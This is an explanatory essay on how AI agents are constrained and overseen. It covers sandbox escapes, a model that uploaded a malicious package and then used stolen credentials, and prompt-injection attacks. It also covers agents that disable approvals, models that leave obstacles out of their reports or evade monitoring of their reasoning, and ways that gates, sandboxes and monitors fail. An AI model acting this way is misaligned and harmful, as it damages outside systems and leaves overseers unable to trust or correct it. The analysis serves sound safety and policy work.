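A useful disposition can cause trouble in the wrong setting. OpenAI wants its models to persist with difficult problems, but 93 per cent of the ExploitGym tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among the 22 per cent that no model had ever solved. The longer OpenAI let an agent work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and reach the message board.

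Two tests of Astra seem to conflict. OpenAI simulated 54,218 programming tasks from its own staff's use of Codex and counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. One flagged agent had enabled every available action, switched off approval for each, and then scheduled an automation. In AISI's test, however, Astra attacked far more often than Sol.

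Both results can be right, because an average over ordinary work says little about rare situations. Suppose one task in 10,000 resembles AISI's exercise, and the model misbehaves in 30 per cent of those. In OpenAI's simulation, this would produce between one and two flags:

54,218 × 0.0001 × 0.3 ≈ 1.6

A model's behavior could become much worse when a task is impossible or a tool is broken, without noticeably changing its overall rate of misbehavior. Deployers should therefore ask how a model behaves in those situations, as well as what its overall rate is.

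Testing has limits even for situations that developers have thought of. If a model completes n independent trials without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the agent's real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

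Newer models are not uniformly better. Anthropic simulated one of its own test breaches, using a hacking task that could not be solved within the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*).

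### Training against prompt injection

Prompt injection tests both instructions and training, because the model has to keep following its user while reading text written to divert it. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes an attack that OpenAI found on its own browser agent. A hostile email contained hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead.

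OpenAI found the attack with a language model it had trained to write injections. The model proposes an injection, receives a simulated agent's response, and revises the text. OpenAI then trains the agent against the successful attacks. After an update in December 2025, the agent detected the hostile email and asked the user what to do. OpenAI nevertheless described deterministic guarantees against injection as "challenging". Each round of training covers the attacks found so far, but an outsider can still try a new one.

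OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't give an attack success rate for either model, so a deployer can't work out the remaining risk from it. In July 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining an injection-style hijacking with two flaws in the surrounding software. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That figure reflects an earlier product and a skilled team, so it isn't an estimate for agents in late 2026.

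A useful success rate would be reported with the number of attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt to failures, and which safeguards were on. The number of attempts matters because a fraudster can email 100 invoices for almost nothing, and some may work even if the success rate per email is low.

### Rules in the model's internal values

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a prompt and choosing a token. Developers can read and change these numbers while the model runs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used them to control which company information a model reveals to whom. They wrote 11,000 questions, with a suitable answer for each of five departments, including sales, finance and legal. The activations for the same question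 formed distinct clusters depending on which department's permissions applied.

The method takes the average activation for each department as its anchor. When a question arrives, the software measures how far the current activation lies from the anchor of the user's own department. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the software refuses. In between, it adds a correction v to the activation h:

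v = α(c_p − h) − β · Σⱼ(cⱼ − h)

Here c_p is the anchor of the user's department, and the sum runs over the departments whose information the user may not see. The numbers α and β set the strength of the pull towards the permitted anchor and the push away from the forbidden ones.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but one is enough to show the idea. Suppose the sales anchor is at 0, the finance anchor is at 10, and a salesperson's question produces an activation of 6. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the correction is 0.5 × (0 − 6) − 0.1 × (10 − 6) = −3.4. The activation moves to 2.6, much closer to the sales anchor.

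The researchers then had attackers pose as members of other departments. The attacks succeeded in 8.4 to 10.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 27.8 to 31.0 per cent when the same department rules were in the prompt. The method made answers 10 to 25 per cent slower.

Steering can affect what a model knows from training, which a file permission cannot remove. But roughly one attack in ten still worked, and if the secret is in a document, it is safer to withhold the document from the model. The experiment used small models that answered questions, so it does not show that steering would stop an agent from making an improper payment. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model over the internet normally lacks. Someone also has to supply examples for every anchor, so the method is less suited to unforeseen cases than a general instruction or a trained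 habit.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought can reveal a problem before the tool call that would cause harm. If the invoice agent writes that it can't find an order but will pay because the supplier sounds impatient, a second model can alert the bookkeeper before the money leaves the account. The payee, account number and amount would all look normal. A monitoring model can also notice misuse of authority that nobody anticipated, because it looks for poor reasons to act and doesn't need a list of forbidden acts.

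Developers can use such readers live, to interrupt an agent, or offline, to examine the record afterwards and help find out what went wrong. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from past training and discovered that it had rewarded the misuse of administrator privileges. It has since extended monitoring to everything Astra does with tools for outside customers.

Monitoring an agent's written reasoning works only if the text contains the relevant reasons, and models don't always write down everything that influences their output. A monitor can also be misled by a bad reason. When Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on its three main test breaches, they caught two. They missed the one by Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody could be harmed. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught these behaviours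 reliably. Anthropic ran that check after the breaches, so it is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle failures the company has not yet seen.

### Why training on the chain of thought can make it less informative

A developer who finds a bad plan in a chain of thought may want to penalise the model for writing it, but this changes the model's incentive to write about the act. The developer can instead use the text to find and repair the faulty task, which changes the incentive to act. In the social media example, OpenAI could make the time adjustable, or stop rewarding the agent for changing it with privileges it shouldn't have used.

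Suppose a training task has no legitimate solution. The agent earns 1 point for appearing to finish it and loses 2 points if a monitor finds an improper plan in its chain of thought.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reports that it cannot finish | 0 |
| Takes an improper shortcut and writes the plan down | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Takes the same shortcut without writing the plan down | 1 |

Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more likely, so in this example it removes the warning and keeps the shortcut. The result would be different if the penalty also depended on the shortcut itself, or if the agent could not do the task without writing out its plan. But a developer who sees fewer alarming plans after training on the text can't tell whether the agent misbehaves less often.

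The loss of information can be large. Suppose 1 per cent of an agent's acts are harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. An unflagged act then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. If training on the text causes the monitor to flag only 30 per cent of harmful acts, that chance rises about sevenfold, to 0.7 per cent.

OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI measured this control with more than 13,000 tasks that required models to modify their reasoning text. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent, according to Financial Express. Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when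 OpenAI instructed it to, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that deliberately pushed the model, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions overall. It has found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. But it treats the trend as serious and wants auditing techniques that don't depend on the chain of thought, such as monitoring activations. OpenAI regards training the model to behave well as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. If the model becomes harder to monitor, it also becomes harder to check whether that training works.

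### When the reasoning and the act disagree

The Mythos 5 breach at Anthropic is a hard case for inspecting an agent's reasoning, because the act would have been excusable if the main premise of the model's written reasoning had been true. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated.

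Anthropic first concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about belief based only on what the models wrote. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record after editing the evidence it had seen. Clearer signs of a real environment made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown individual tool results, without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

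The invoice agent that pays a supplier's former owner because the firm's list is out of date also reasons impeccably and causes harm. But if the firm corrects the list and reruns the task, the agent pays the right account, so the payment did depend on the stated reason. Mythos 5's stated reason was that nothing was real, and weakening that reason changed little. Reading either record alone would not reveal this difference. A firm can test its own agent in the same way. In a copy of its system without a working payment tool, it can mark some old orders as returned and see whether the agent still tries to pay.

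Opus 4.7 failed differently. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the attack was authorised because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped with this failure.

In the reverse case, bad reasoning leads to a harmless act. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and wrongly decided that it had reached a replica of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped attacking. In most reruns, however, the model continued the attack, so Anthropic thinks the good outcome may have been luck.

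The invoice agent could be lucky in the same way. Suppose it writes that the bookkeeper never reads the reports, skips the search for an order, and pays an invoice that happens to be due. The bank statement is correct and no rule was triggered, but the same shortcut would let a false invoice through next week. A monitor that reads the agent's plan can catch the habit before it causes a loss. It could also stop good work, because an agent that describes how a fraudster might alter an account number may be checking for such changes. The sensible response to a flag is therefore to hold the payment and look for the order, which shows whether the payment is due, however the agent's text should be read.

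## Limits on action and limits on reasoning compared

Rules in the harness and habits trained into the model protect the invoice firm in different ways, and the firm has to decide how much to rely on each. There are serious arguments for relying on only one of them, but both arguments depend on premises that don't hold. One is that if the rules were good enough, the model's intentions might not matter. The other is that rules might only hinder a good enough model.

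### The argument for boundaries

1. A model harms others only through external effects.
2. External effects pass through a limited set of interfaces, such as the bank's payment operation.
3. Checks at those interfaces work whether or not the model is well disposed.
4. The checks can tell harmful acts from harmless ones.

If all four premises are true and the deployer checks every interface, boundaries are enough. They are attractive partly because a firm can read and test a payment rule, while nobody can reliably read a model's intentions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that can write a valid order to a stockbroker. Neither this ability nor the role in its instructions gives the agent authority to place the order, so other software has to block the order when the agent tries to place it, instead of trusting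 the agent to stay in its role.

### Advice that a person acts on

An agent without a payment tool can still cause a loss if the bookkeeper follows its bad advice. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) raises the more worrying possibility that a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it tools. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that a highly capable system might talk a poorly informed user into granting more permissions. For example, the invoice agent might report that payments keep failing because the €2,000 limit is too low. If the bookkeeper then raises the limit, the agent will have gained permission to make larger payments without submitting a payment request.

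A defender of boundaries can reply that text on the bookkeeper's screen is an external effect and the screen is another interface. The premise then holds, but a check at the screen would have to separate honest advice from misleading advice, which a list of account numbers cannot do. Limiting what the person can do as well is more useful. If changing the payment limit requires two people, persuading the bookkeeper is not enough. This works for payments, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug can act on the answer without any harness checking that action.

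### Openings nobody listed

A computer has a finite number of interfaces, but a deployer can check only those it knows about, and an interface may carry more than its designers intended. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a server meant for installing software. Even if the invoice agent has no tool for sending email, it could tell the paper supplier a competitor's prices through the reference field of a bank transfer, which carries a line of text to the recipient.

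The usual reply is to use a fail-safe default and make each permitted route as narrow as possible, for example by having the harness fill in the reference field with the invoice number. This is sound advice, but it depends on the software that enforces the default, and attacking that software is the only way to find out how good it is.

### An experiment with separated duties

Separation of duties is an old rule in accounting that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies it to agents that run commands on a Windows computer. In this system, a planner drafts an action. A policy gate, which is an ordinary program with 17 rules, then allows the action, refuses it or asks for approval. An executor carries out only what the gate has passed, and an auditor reviews the records afterwards.

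The agent can submit an action as a form with fixed fields instead of a command, so the gate doesn't have to work out what a line of code would do. Each approval covers only the exact file the gate checked and can be used only once.

Jing wrote 313 test cases and finalized them before testing any version of the system. Of these, 54 are ordinary operations, 74 are openly dangerous operations, and 122 are attacks that disguise a dangerous operation, for instance by writing the path to a protected file in an unusual form. Another 31 tamper with an approved action or reuse its approval, and 32 break part of the system to see whether it fails safely. The attack success rate below is the share of disguised attacks that the system let through, excluding five that could not have run anyway. Jing compared eight versions, and these five show the main steps.

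| Version | Attack success | Ordinary operations refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, no checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles, plus a check that the approved file is unchanged | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, plus a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The last two versions differ only in the sandbox, which stopped 27 of the 36 attacks that were still getting through. The gate tended to miss commands that reached a forbidden place by an unusual route, but the sandbox blocks the place whatever the route. The file check made no difference to these attacks because it is meant to stop tampering with approvals. It raised the share of tampering attempts blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 per cent.

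The 7.7 per cent is a prediction from a simplified model of how the sandbox behaves, because Jing did not run every attack against the real one. Jing then ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that tested it, five (7.6 per cent) had an effect. The close match is partly luck, since none of the five attacks that the model had predicted would succeed did so. A comparison of the same commands with the real sandbox on and off is better evidence. In 88 usable pairs, the sandbox blocked 45 commands that ran without it, and no command ran only when the sandbox was on.

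One of the five successful attacks deleted a file outside the agent's workspace. The sandbox blocked writing on every drive but blocked deletion only on the drive that held the workspace. Jing had assumed in a simplified model that a ban on writing implied a ban on deleting, so nobody had listed this opening, even though the system's builder was looking for openings. In an early run without the sandbox, two commands escaped the test setup and deleted a protected file from the live system. Jing then restored the file.

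The sandbox refused six of 54 ordinary operations. The simplified model had refused 11, but five of those only read files, which the real sandbox allows. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 22 per cent. If the sandbox refused the invoice firm's 400 monthly payments at the observed rate of 11.1 per cent, the bookkeeper would have to make about 44 by hand. Jing traces the refusals to a mismatch between the gate, which allowed work in a temporary folder, and the sandbox, which did not, so some of them look avoidable.

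Jing also had three language models make the gate's decisions, with instructions to require approval before anything dangerous. Of 59 disguised attacks, the models let through 53, 56 and 59. The scoring is harsh because it counts a request for approval as permission, assuming that the agent would approve its own request. A firm whose bookkeeper answers such requests would let fewer attacks through. Jing scored the gate the same way, so the large difference between the models and the full system remains, although the two were tested on different samples of cases.

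### A model that finds flaws in the barrier

A program that compares two account numbers gives the same answer whether the agent is honest or malicious. But a model that is good at finding software flaws may be able to change the program or get around it, and whether it tries depends on its disposition. The check therefore works regardless of the model's intentions only if the model cannot defeat it, and a check that stopped one model may not stop a more capable one.

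Jing's results are not conclusive, because the study assumes that the agent cannot modify the gate, its rules or its records. They do show how easily a builder can overlook a flaw, since testing uncovered four defects that a design review had missed. One defect let an agent get a file approved, replace it, and have the executor run the replacement. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, describe mandatory approval and interruption as constraints that an agent cannot bypass, but this requires someone to build them that way and keep checking that they work.

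The best reply is to put the decisive check where the agent has almost no access to it. If the bank itself enforces the list of approved accounts, the check runs on the bank's computers, and the agent can only send a payment request with a few fixed fields. A flaw in the harness then gives the agent very little. A firm can also leave out a resource altogether, since the agent can't steal a key for foreign transfers if none exists. This reply is convincing for a payment agent but much less so for an agent that writes and runs code, because its work requires constant contact with the software that confines it.

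If a person can widen an agent's sandbox, its limits depend partly on that person's decisions. In Jing's unattended test, the agent asked for wider access once and failed because nobody was there to grant it. Jing did not measure what happens when somebody is there, but points out that people can be persuaded.

### Harm from acts that the rules permit

The weakest of the four premises is that checks can tell harmful acts from harmless ones. The invoice firm's rules already miss a payment for returned paper, and harmful combinations of acts are even harder to catch. *ToolGuardian* (2026) reports tests of a security system for agents' tool calls. When the researchers removed the rules about how data moves between calls, the system still judged single calls correctly but missed harmful combinations.

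Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, distinguish two kinds of harmful combination. In one, the harm adds up within a single run. They gave an agent built on the open model Qwen3-30B a calendar task in which each disclosure was allowed but the total could exceed what the user had agreed to. The agent disclosed more than agreed in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each act with the declared purpose reduced this only to 20. A guard that kept a running total reduced it to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Having the monitor keep count, as the invoice firm's harness does with its €10,000 daily cap, is therefore a good reply to this objection.

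In the other kind, there is nothing to count. Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Slots 10 and 11 are both free. When another slot holds an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10, and when that slot holds a confidential interview, it offers slot 11. Both offers are true and permitted, yet a colleague who knows the pattern can learn about the interview. Pandey and colleagues state the rule it breaks as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

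if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low is the task and other ordinary inputs, hi is the sensitive information the agent can read, and D picks out the part of hi that the agent may use, which in this case is whether each slot is free. What the agent discloses is obs, and α keeps only the aspects of the disclosure that matter to the policy. If everything the agent may use is the same in two runs, those aspects of what it discloses must also be the same.

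A single run can never break this rule, because any run is consistent with itself. So a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect a violation, however capable it is. When nine language models judged the assistant's steps one by one, eight approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked at least one step in three trials. When shown both runs together, eight of the nine detected the violation every time, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17 of 30 trials.

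At the invoice firm, the agent might decide which supplier to pay first. It is allowed to use the due dates, but not a confidential note that one supplier is close to bankruptcy. Any order of payments looks reasonable, so the firm would have to rerun the agent on the week's invoices without the note to see whether it had made a difference.

The proof is narrower than it first sounds, so a defender of boundaries can still reply. It applies only to monitors that never raise a false alarm, and a firm can tolerate some false alarms if they are easy to check. It also covers only detection, and the firm can prevent the note from influencing the payment schedule by never showing it to the agent that schedules payments. Pandey and colleagues mention this solution and note that it requires an extra run of the agent and gives up any good the hidden information might have done. Here, that good could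 be paying the supplier on time, since a supplier close to bankruptcy may be the one that most needs the money.

### A perfect barrier around an ill-disposed agent

Suppose the barrier has no flaws, so every route out of the computer has a check and the checks enforce the firm's payment policy exactly. Suppose also that the agent inside is trying to do as much damage as it can.

The ill-disposed agent can't pay a stranger or exceed €10,000 a day. But it can pay approved suppliers for goods that never arrived, in amounts just under €2,000, and over 20 working days it could misdirect €200,000 before anyone looked at the books. It can also leave invoices unpaid until the late fees arrive. An honest agent with the same permissions would lose a small part of this sum through scattered errors, while the ill-disposed agent would aim for all of it. The agent's disposition therefore largely determines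 how close the firm's losses come to the maximum its limits allow.

The firm could lower the cap, but a cap of zero would protect it completely only by stopping the agent from paying anyone. An agent that can make useful payments can also make bad ones, unless another program can fully check the result. If the agent only sorted invoices by date, an ordinary program could quickly verify the order, and the agent's intentions would hardly matter. Limits on action alone come closest to being enough for this kind of work, where checking is much easier than doing.

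### The argument for a good disposition

The opposite argument also has four premises.

1. A well-disposed agent tries not to harm anyone and to do what its user wants.
2. It knows enough to recognise which acts would do harm.
3. It stays well disposed in every situation, including under attack.
4. People can tell that it is well disposed.

If all this is true, boundaries prevent no harm and only interfere with useful work, as they did in six of Jing's 54 ordinary operations.

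The first premise is close to a definition, but it hides a conflict between the firm, which may want to pay as late as possible, and the paper supplier, which wants its money. A defender can answer that a well-disposed agent gives weight to both interests, but people disagree about how much weight each should get. A due date in a contract settles the question, so the agent doesn't have to.

To test the second premise, suppose that the agent is well meaning and has unlimited authority over the firm's money. A fraudster sends it convincing messages, apparently from the bank, warning that criminals have taken over the firm's account and that the balance must be moved to a safe account within the hour. The agent checks what it can, but the website and telephone number in the messages also belong to the fraudster. It transfers everything because it wants to protect the firm. Criminals use the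 same story on conscientious people. If the supplier list had been in place, the harness would have refused the transfer because the "safe" account isn't on the list.

The defender's best reply is that a wise agent knows it can be wrong, so it would distrust urgency, call the bookkeeper, and refuse to hold so much authority in the first place. This is a good description of a well-disposed agent, but such an agent would ask the firm for boundaries, so the defender has conceded that they are needed. The agent's own rules can't fully replace those boundaries, because the fraudster's story is designed to convince it that today is the exception.

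Whether a good disposition lasts depends partly on training. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making models safe with seven conditions in which such methods might fail. The three methods that are easiest to add to current training rely on ratings from people, ratings from other models, and supervision by a weaker party, and they share almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail, for instance, if a model learned to behave well only during training. Combining these methods may therefore help less than it seems to. The best available reply to this concern is that other methods have different weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical, however, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory.

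Dispositions also vary between models. In the calendar task where Qwen3-30B often disclosed too much, Gemma-4 never did. A firm that replaces one model with another changes this protection even if its rules stay the same, and it may not notice.

Pandey and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling problem 80 times and found no leak. This is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent. They conclude that safety here depends on a property of the model that nobody can verify and that the next model may lack. Firms also trust employees whose characters they can't verify, but they give even trusted bookkeepers a spending limit and have someone else audit the accounts.

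### What a second layer adds

Since neither kind of safeguard is enough on its own, a firm will want both, and the gain from combining them depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose that 2 per cent of harmful attempts get past one safeguard and 5 per cent get past the other. If the failures are independent, 0.1 per cent (0.02 × 0.05) get past both.

Now suppose that 0.5 per cent of attempts defeat both layers at once, because of some weakness the layers share. These attempts are already part of the 2 per cent and the 5 per cent. If p and q are the two failure rates and c is the shared part, and the remaining failures are independent, the share that passes both is

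P = c + (p − c)(q − c) / (1 − c) = 0.005 + (0.015 × 0.045) / 0.995 ≈ 0.57 per cent

Of 10,000 harmful attempts, about 57 now succeed instead of 10, although each layer taken alone looks exactly as good as before.

| First layer fails | Second layer fails | Both fail from a shared cause | Attempts that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | none | 0.10% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.57% |
| 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.51% |
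| 2% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.33% |

Halving the shared weakness helps much more than making the second layer five times as reliable, which barely helps if the weakness remains. Shared weaknesses matter even more when there are more layers. Dung and Mai calculate that ten layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion attempts if their failures were independent, but once in ten if they always failed on the same occasions.

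Engineers call these common-cause failures, which Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* defines as multiple failures with a shared cause. Software is prone to them even when different people write it. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately developed programs fail independently. According to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, 27 programmers each wrote a program to the same requirements, and each program went through a million tests. Many failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability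 that life-critical systems need. A firm that multiplies two small failure rates together is assuming independence, usually without having tested it.

At the invoice firm, a fixed rule and a reviewing model might both check the account number against the supplier list. If someone has tampered with the list, both will pass the payment. A second layer helps more if it uses different evidence, such as the delivery note. This is a reason to combine a boundary with a constraint on reasoning instead of using two of either. Jing observes that fixed rules miss disguised commands that a model might understand, and that wording that persuades a model has no effect on a fixed rule. Jing did not test the two together.

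Even for this combination, the percentages are averages over a mix of attempts. An attacker who finds one that works will repeat it, so the average soon stops predicting how often attacks succeed. A more capable model may also be better at both finding flaws in a sandbox and keeping its plans out of its chain of thought, which would weaken both layers at once.

### Regulating authority instead of intelligence

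In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary from the start of that month, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. If both reports are exact, the bill presented three weeks later no longer covered systems that only match humans, unless they could plan and carry out such destruction or disempowerment.

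Gleb Tsipursky, who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes an additional approach in a 2026 opinion piece for Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He would tie safeguards to an agent's authority. A program that summarises memos would face light rules, while an agent that can log in to live systems, run code or spend money would need isolation, limited credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, logs and a reliable way to shut it down. His main reason is that authority is easier to observe than intelligence, because a system either can or cannot reach a protected database.

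Parts of this idea already appear in draft legislation. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would let consumers appoint an agent to deal with large online platforms, and it defines such an agent as one whose authorisation is documented, limited in scope and revocable (Goodman, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, 2026). Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, seeks national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in company and government networks (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). Identification matters because no one can regulate the authority of an organisation's agents until the organisation knows which agents it runs.

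Authority is harder to observe than Tsipursky suggests. Interviewees for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described large differences in agents' authority within a single organisation, such as agents that modernise old software autonomously while people keep control of major design decisions. A regulator would therefore have to look at each use rather than each company. An agent's real authority can also exceed its authority on paper. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, so a form might have recorded no internet access until agents got out of the sandboxes.

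Regulators could require tests instead of forms. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends tests in which someone tries to misuse an agent's authority, or withdraws it halfway through a task. It also recommends that an agent pass on no more authority than the person behind it intended to grant. Without that condition, a company could divide one powerful agent into several that each qualify for the light rules.

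A harder objection is that the same permission lets some models do far more than others. A model that can find flaws in a sandbox, for example, can do much more with permission to run code there than a model that can't. Rules on authority therefore have to take some account of ability. They can be based on specific skills that evaluators can measure, such as breaking out of a standard sandbox, rather than on whether a system is more intelligent than people. Tsipursky wants evaluators to test for some of this, including whether agents seek greater privileges, so his proposal already extends somewhat beyond authority.

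The proposal also needs to cover agents before companies deploy them. Rules that apply only at deployment would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which came out of an internal test. A rule based on authority would also place a memo assistant with no authority in the lightest category, even though it can mislead a very large number of readers.

Reversibility would be a useful addition to the categories. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk for high-stakes tasks. Under such a rule, the invoice firm might need little more than a capped bank key, a 24-hour hold and a log. If the firm later let the agent run its own code on the same computer as the bank key, it would have to show that the sandbox can contain the particular model it uses, and show this again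 whenever it changed the model.

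## Whether an agent's harmful act can leave nobody responsible

A firm with payment caps, a careful reviewer and a well-trained model will still sometimes pay the wrong company. Some philosophers argue that there may then be a "responsibility gap", where nobody is responsible because no person chose the payment or could have predicted it. Whether such gaps exist depends partly on the meaning of "responsible", which has at least five common uses.

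### Five kinds of responsibility

Suppose the invoice firm buys from two approved suppliers with similar names. One sells paper and the other sells packaging. The agent reads the paper supplier's invoice for €1,840, wrongly concludes that both names belong to the same company, and pays the packaging supplier. The payment breaks none of the firm's rules, so the harness forwards it. The packaging supplier goes bankrupt before anyone notices the mistake, and the paper supplier pays €45 in overdraft charges while it waits for its money.

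| Kind of responsibility | Question | The wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose conduct helped to bring about the harm? | The agent's, but also that of the firm, which put it to work, and of the developer, which trained the model |
| Duty to prevent | Who had the job of preventing the harm? | The firm, which controls the supplier list and the harness, and the bookkeeper, as far as her job includes checking payments |
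| Blameworthiness | Who did wrong without a good excuse? | The firm's owner, if she ignored an earlier mix-up; possibly nobody, if she tested the agent properly |
| Answerability | Who owes an explanation? | The firm owes one to the paper supplier; the vendor and the developer owe one to the firm |
| Liability | Who has to pay? | The firm, which still owes the paper supplier €1,840, whoever made the mistake |

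A person can have one of these responsibilities without the others. An insurer may have to pay for a harm it did nothing to cause, and a bookkeeper who made no mistake may still owe a supplier an explanation. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), points out that these responsibilities tend to coincide when a person does harm. A drunk driver who injures a pedestrian has caused the injury, deserves blame for it, and has to pay compensation and serve time in jail. When a robot causes the injury, the responsibilities may not all fall on the same party.

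The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility in general with liability. The invoice firm could pay the paper supplier within a day of the complaint without knowing what went wrong.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

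1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Nobody has enough control over a particular act of a learning machine, because nobody can predict it.
3. The machine itself is not responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for that act.

Matthias supports the first premise with examples of ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down the house, we hold them responsible, but if the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Instructions matter because they give users control over a machine by telling them what it will do. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody had control, so we blame nobody,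 and society bears the cost.

Matthias supports the second premise with the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in a building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings while in use. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it can make mistakes along the way even if it has been proven that it will eventually perform well. Matthias adds that nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its numbers, and that a software agent often works out of its maker's sight.

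The parameters of the model in an invoice agent usually stay fixed while it works, so a developer can test the same model that the firm uses, which makes it more predictable than the lift. But every email gives the model a new context, and nobody can work out from its parameters how it will handle two similar names. The second premise is therefore somewhat plausible even when the model doesn't learn during use.

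Matthias thinks society needs such machines and does not conclude that we should give them up. He wants moral practice and legislation to deal with the responsibility gap.

### Sparrow's version for weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who were trying to surrender. He considers three candidates:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, they can no more answer for its choices than parents can for those of grown-up children.
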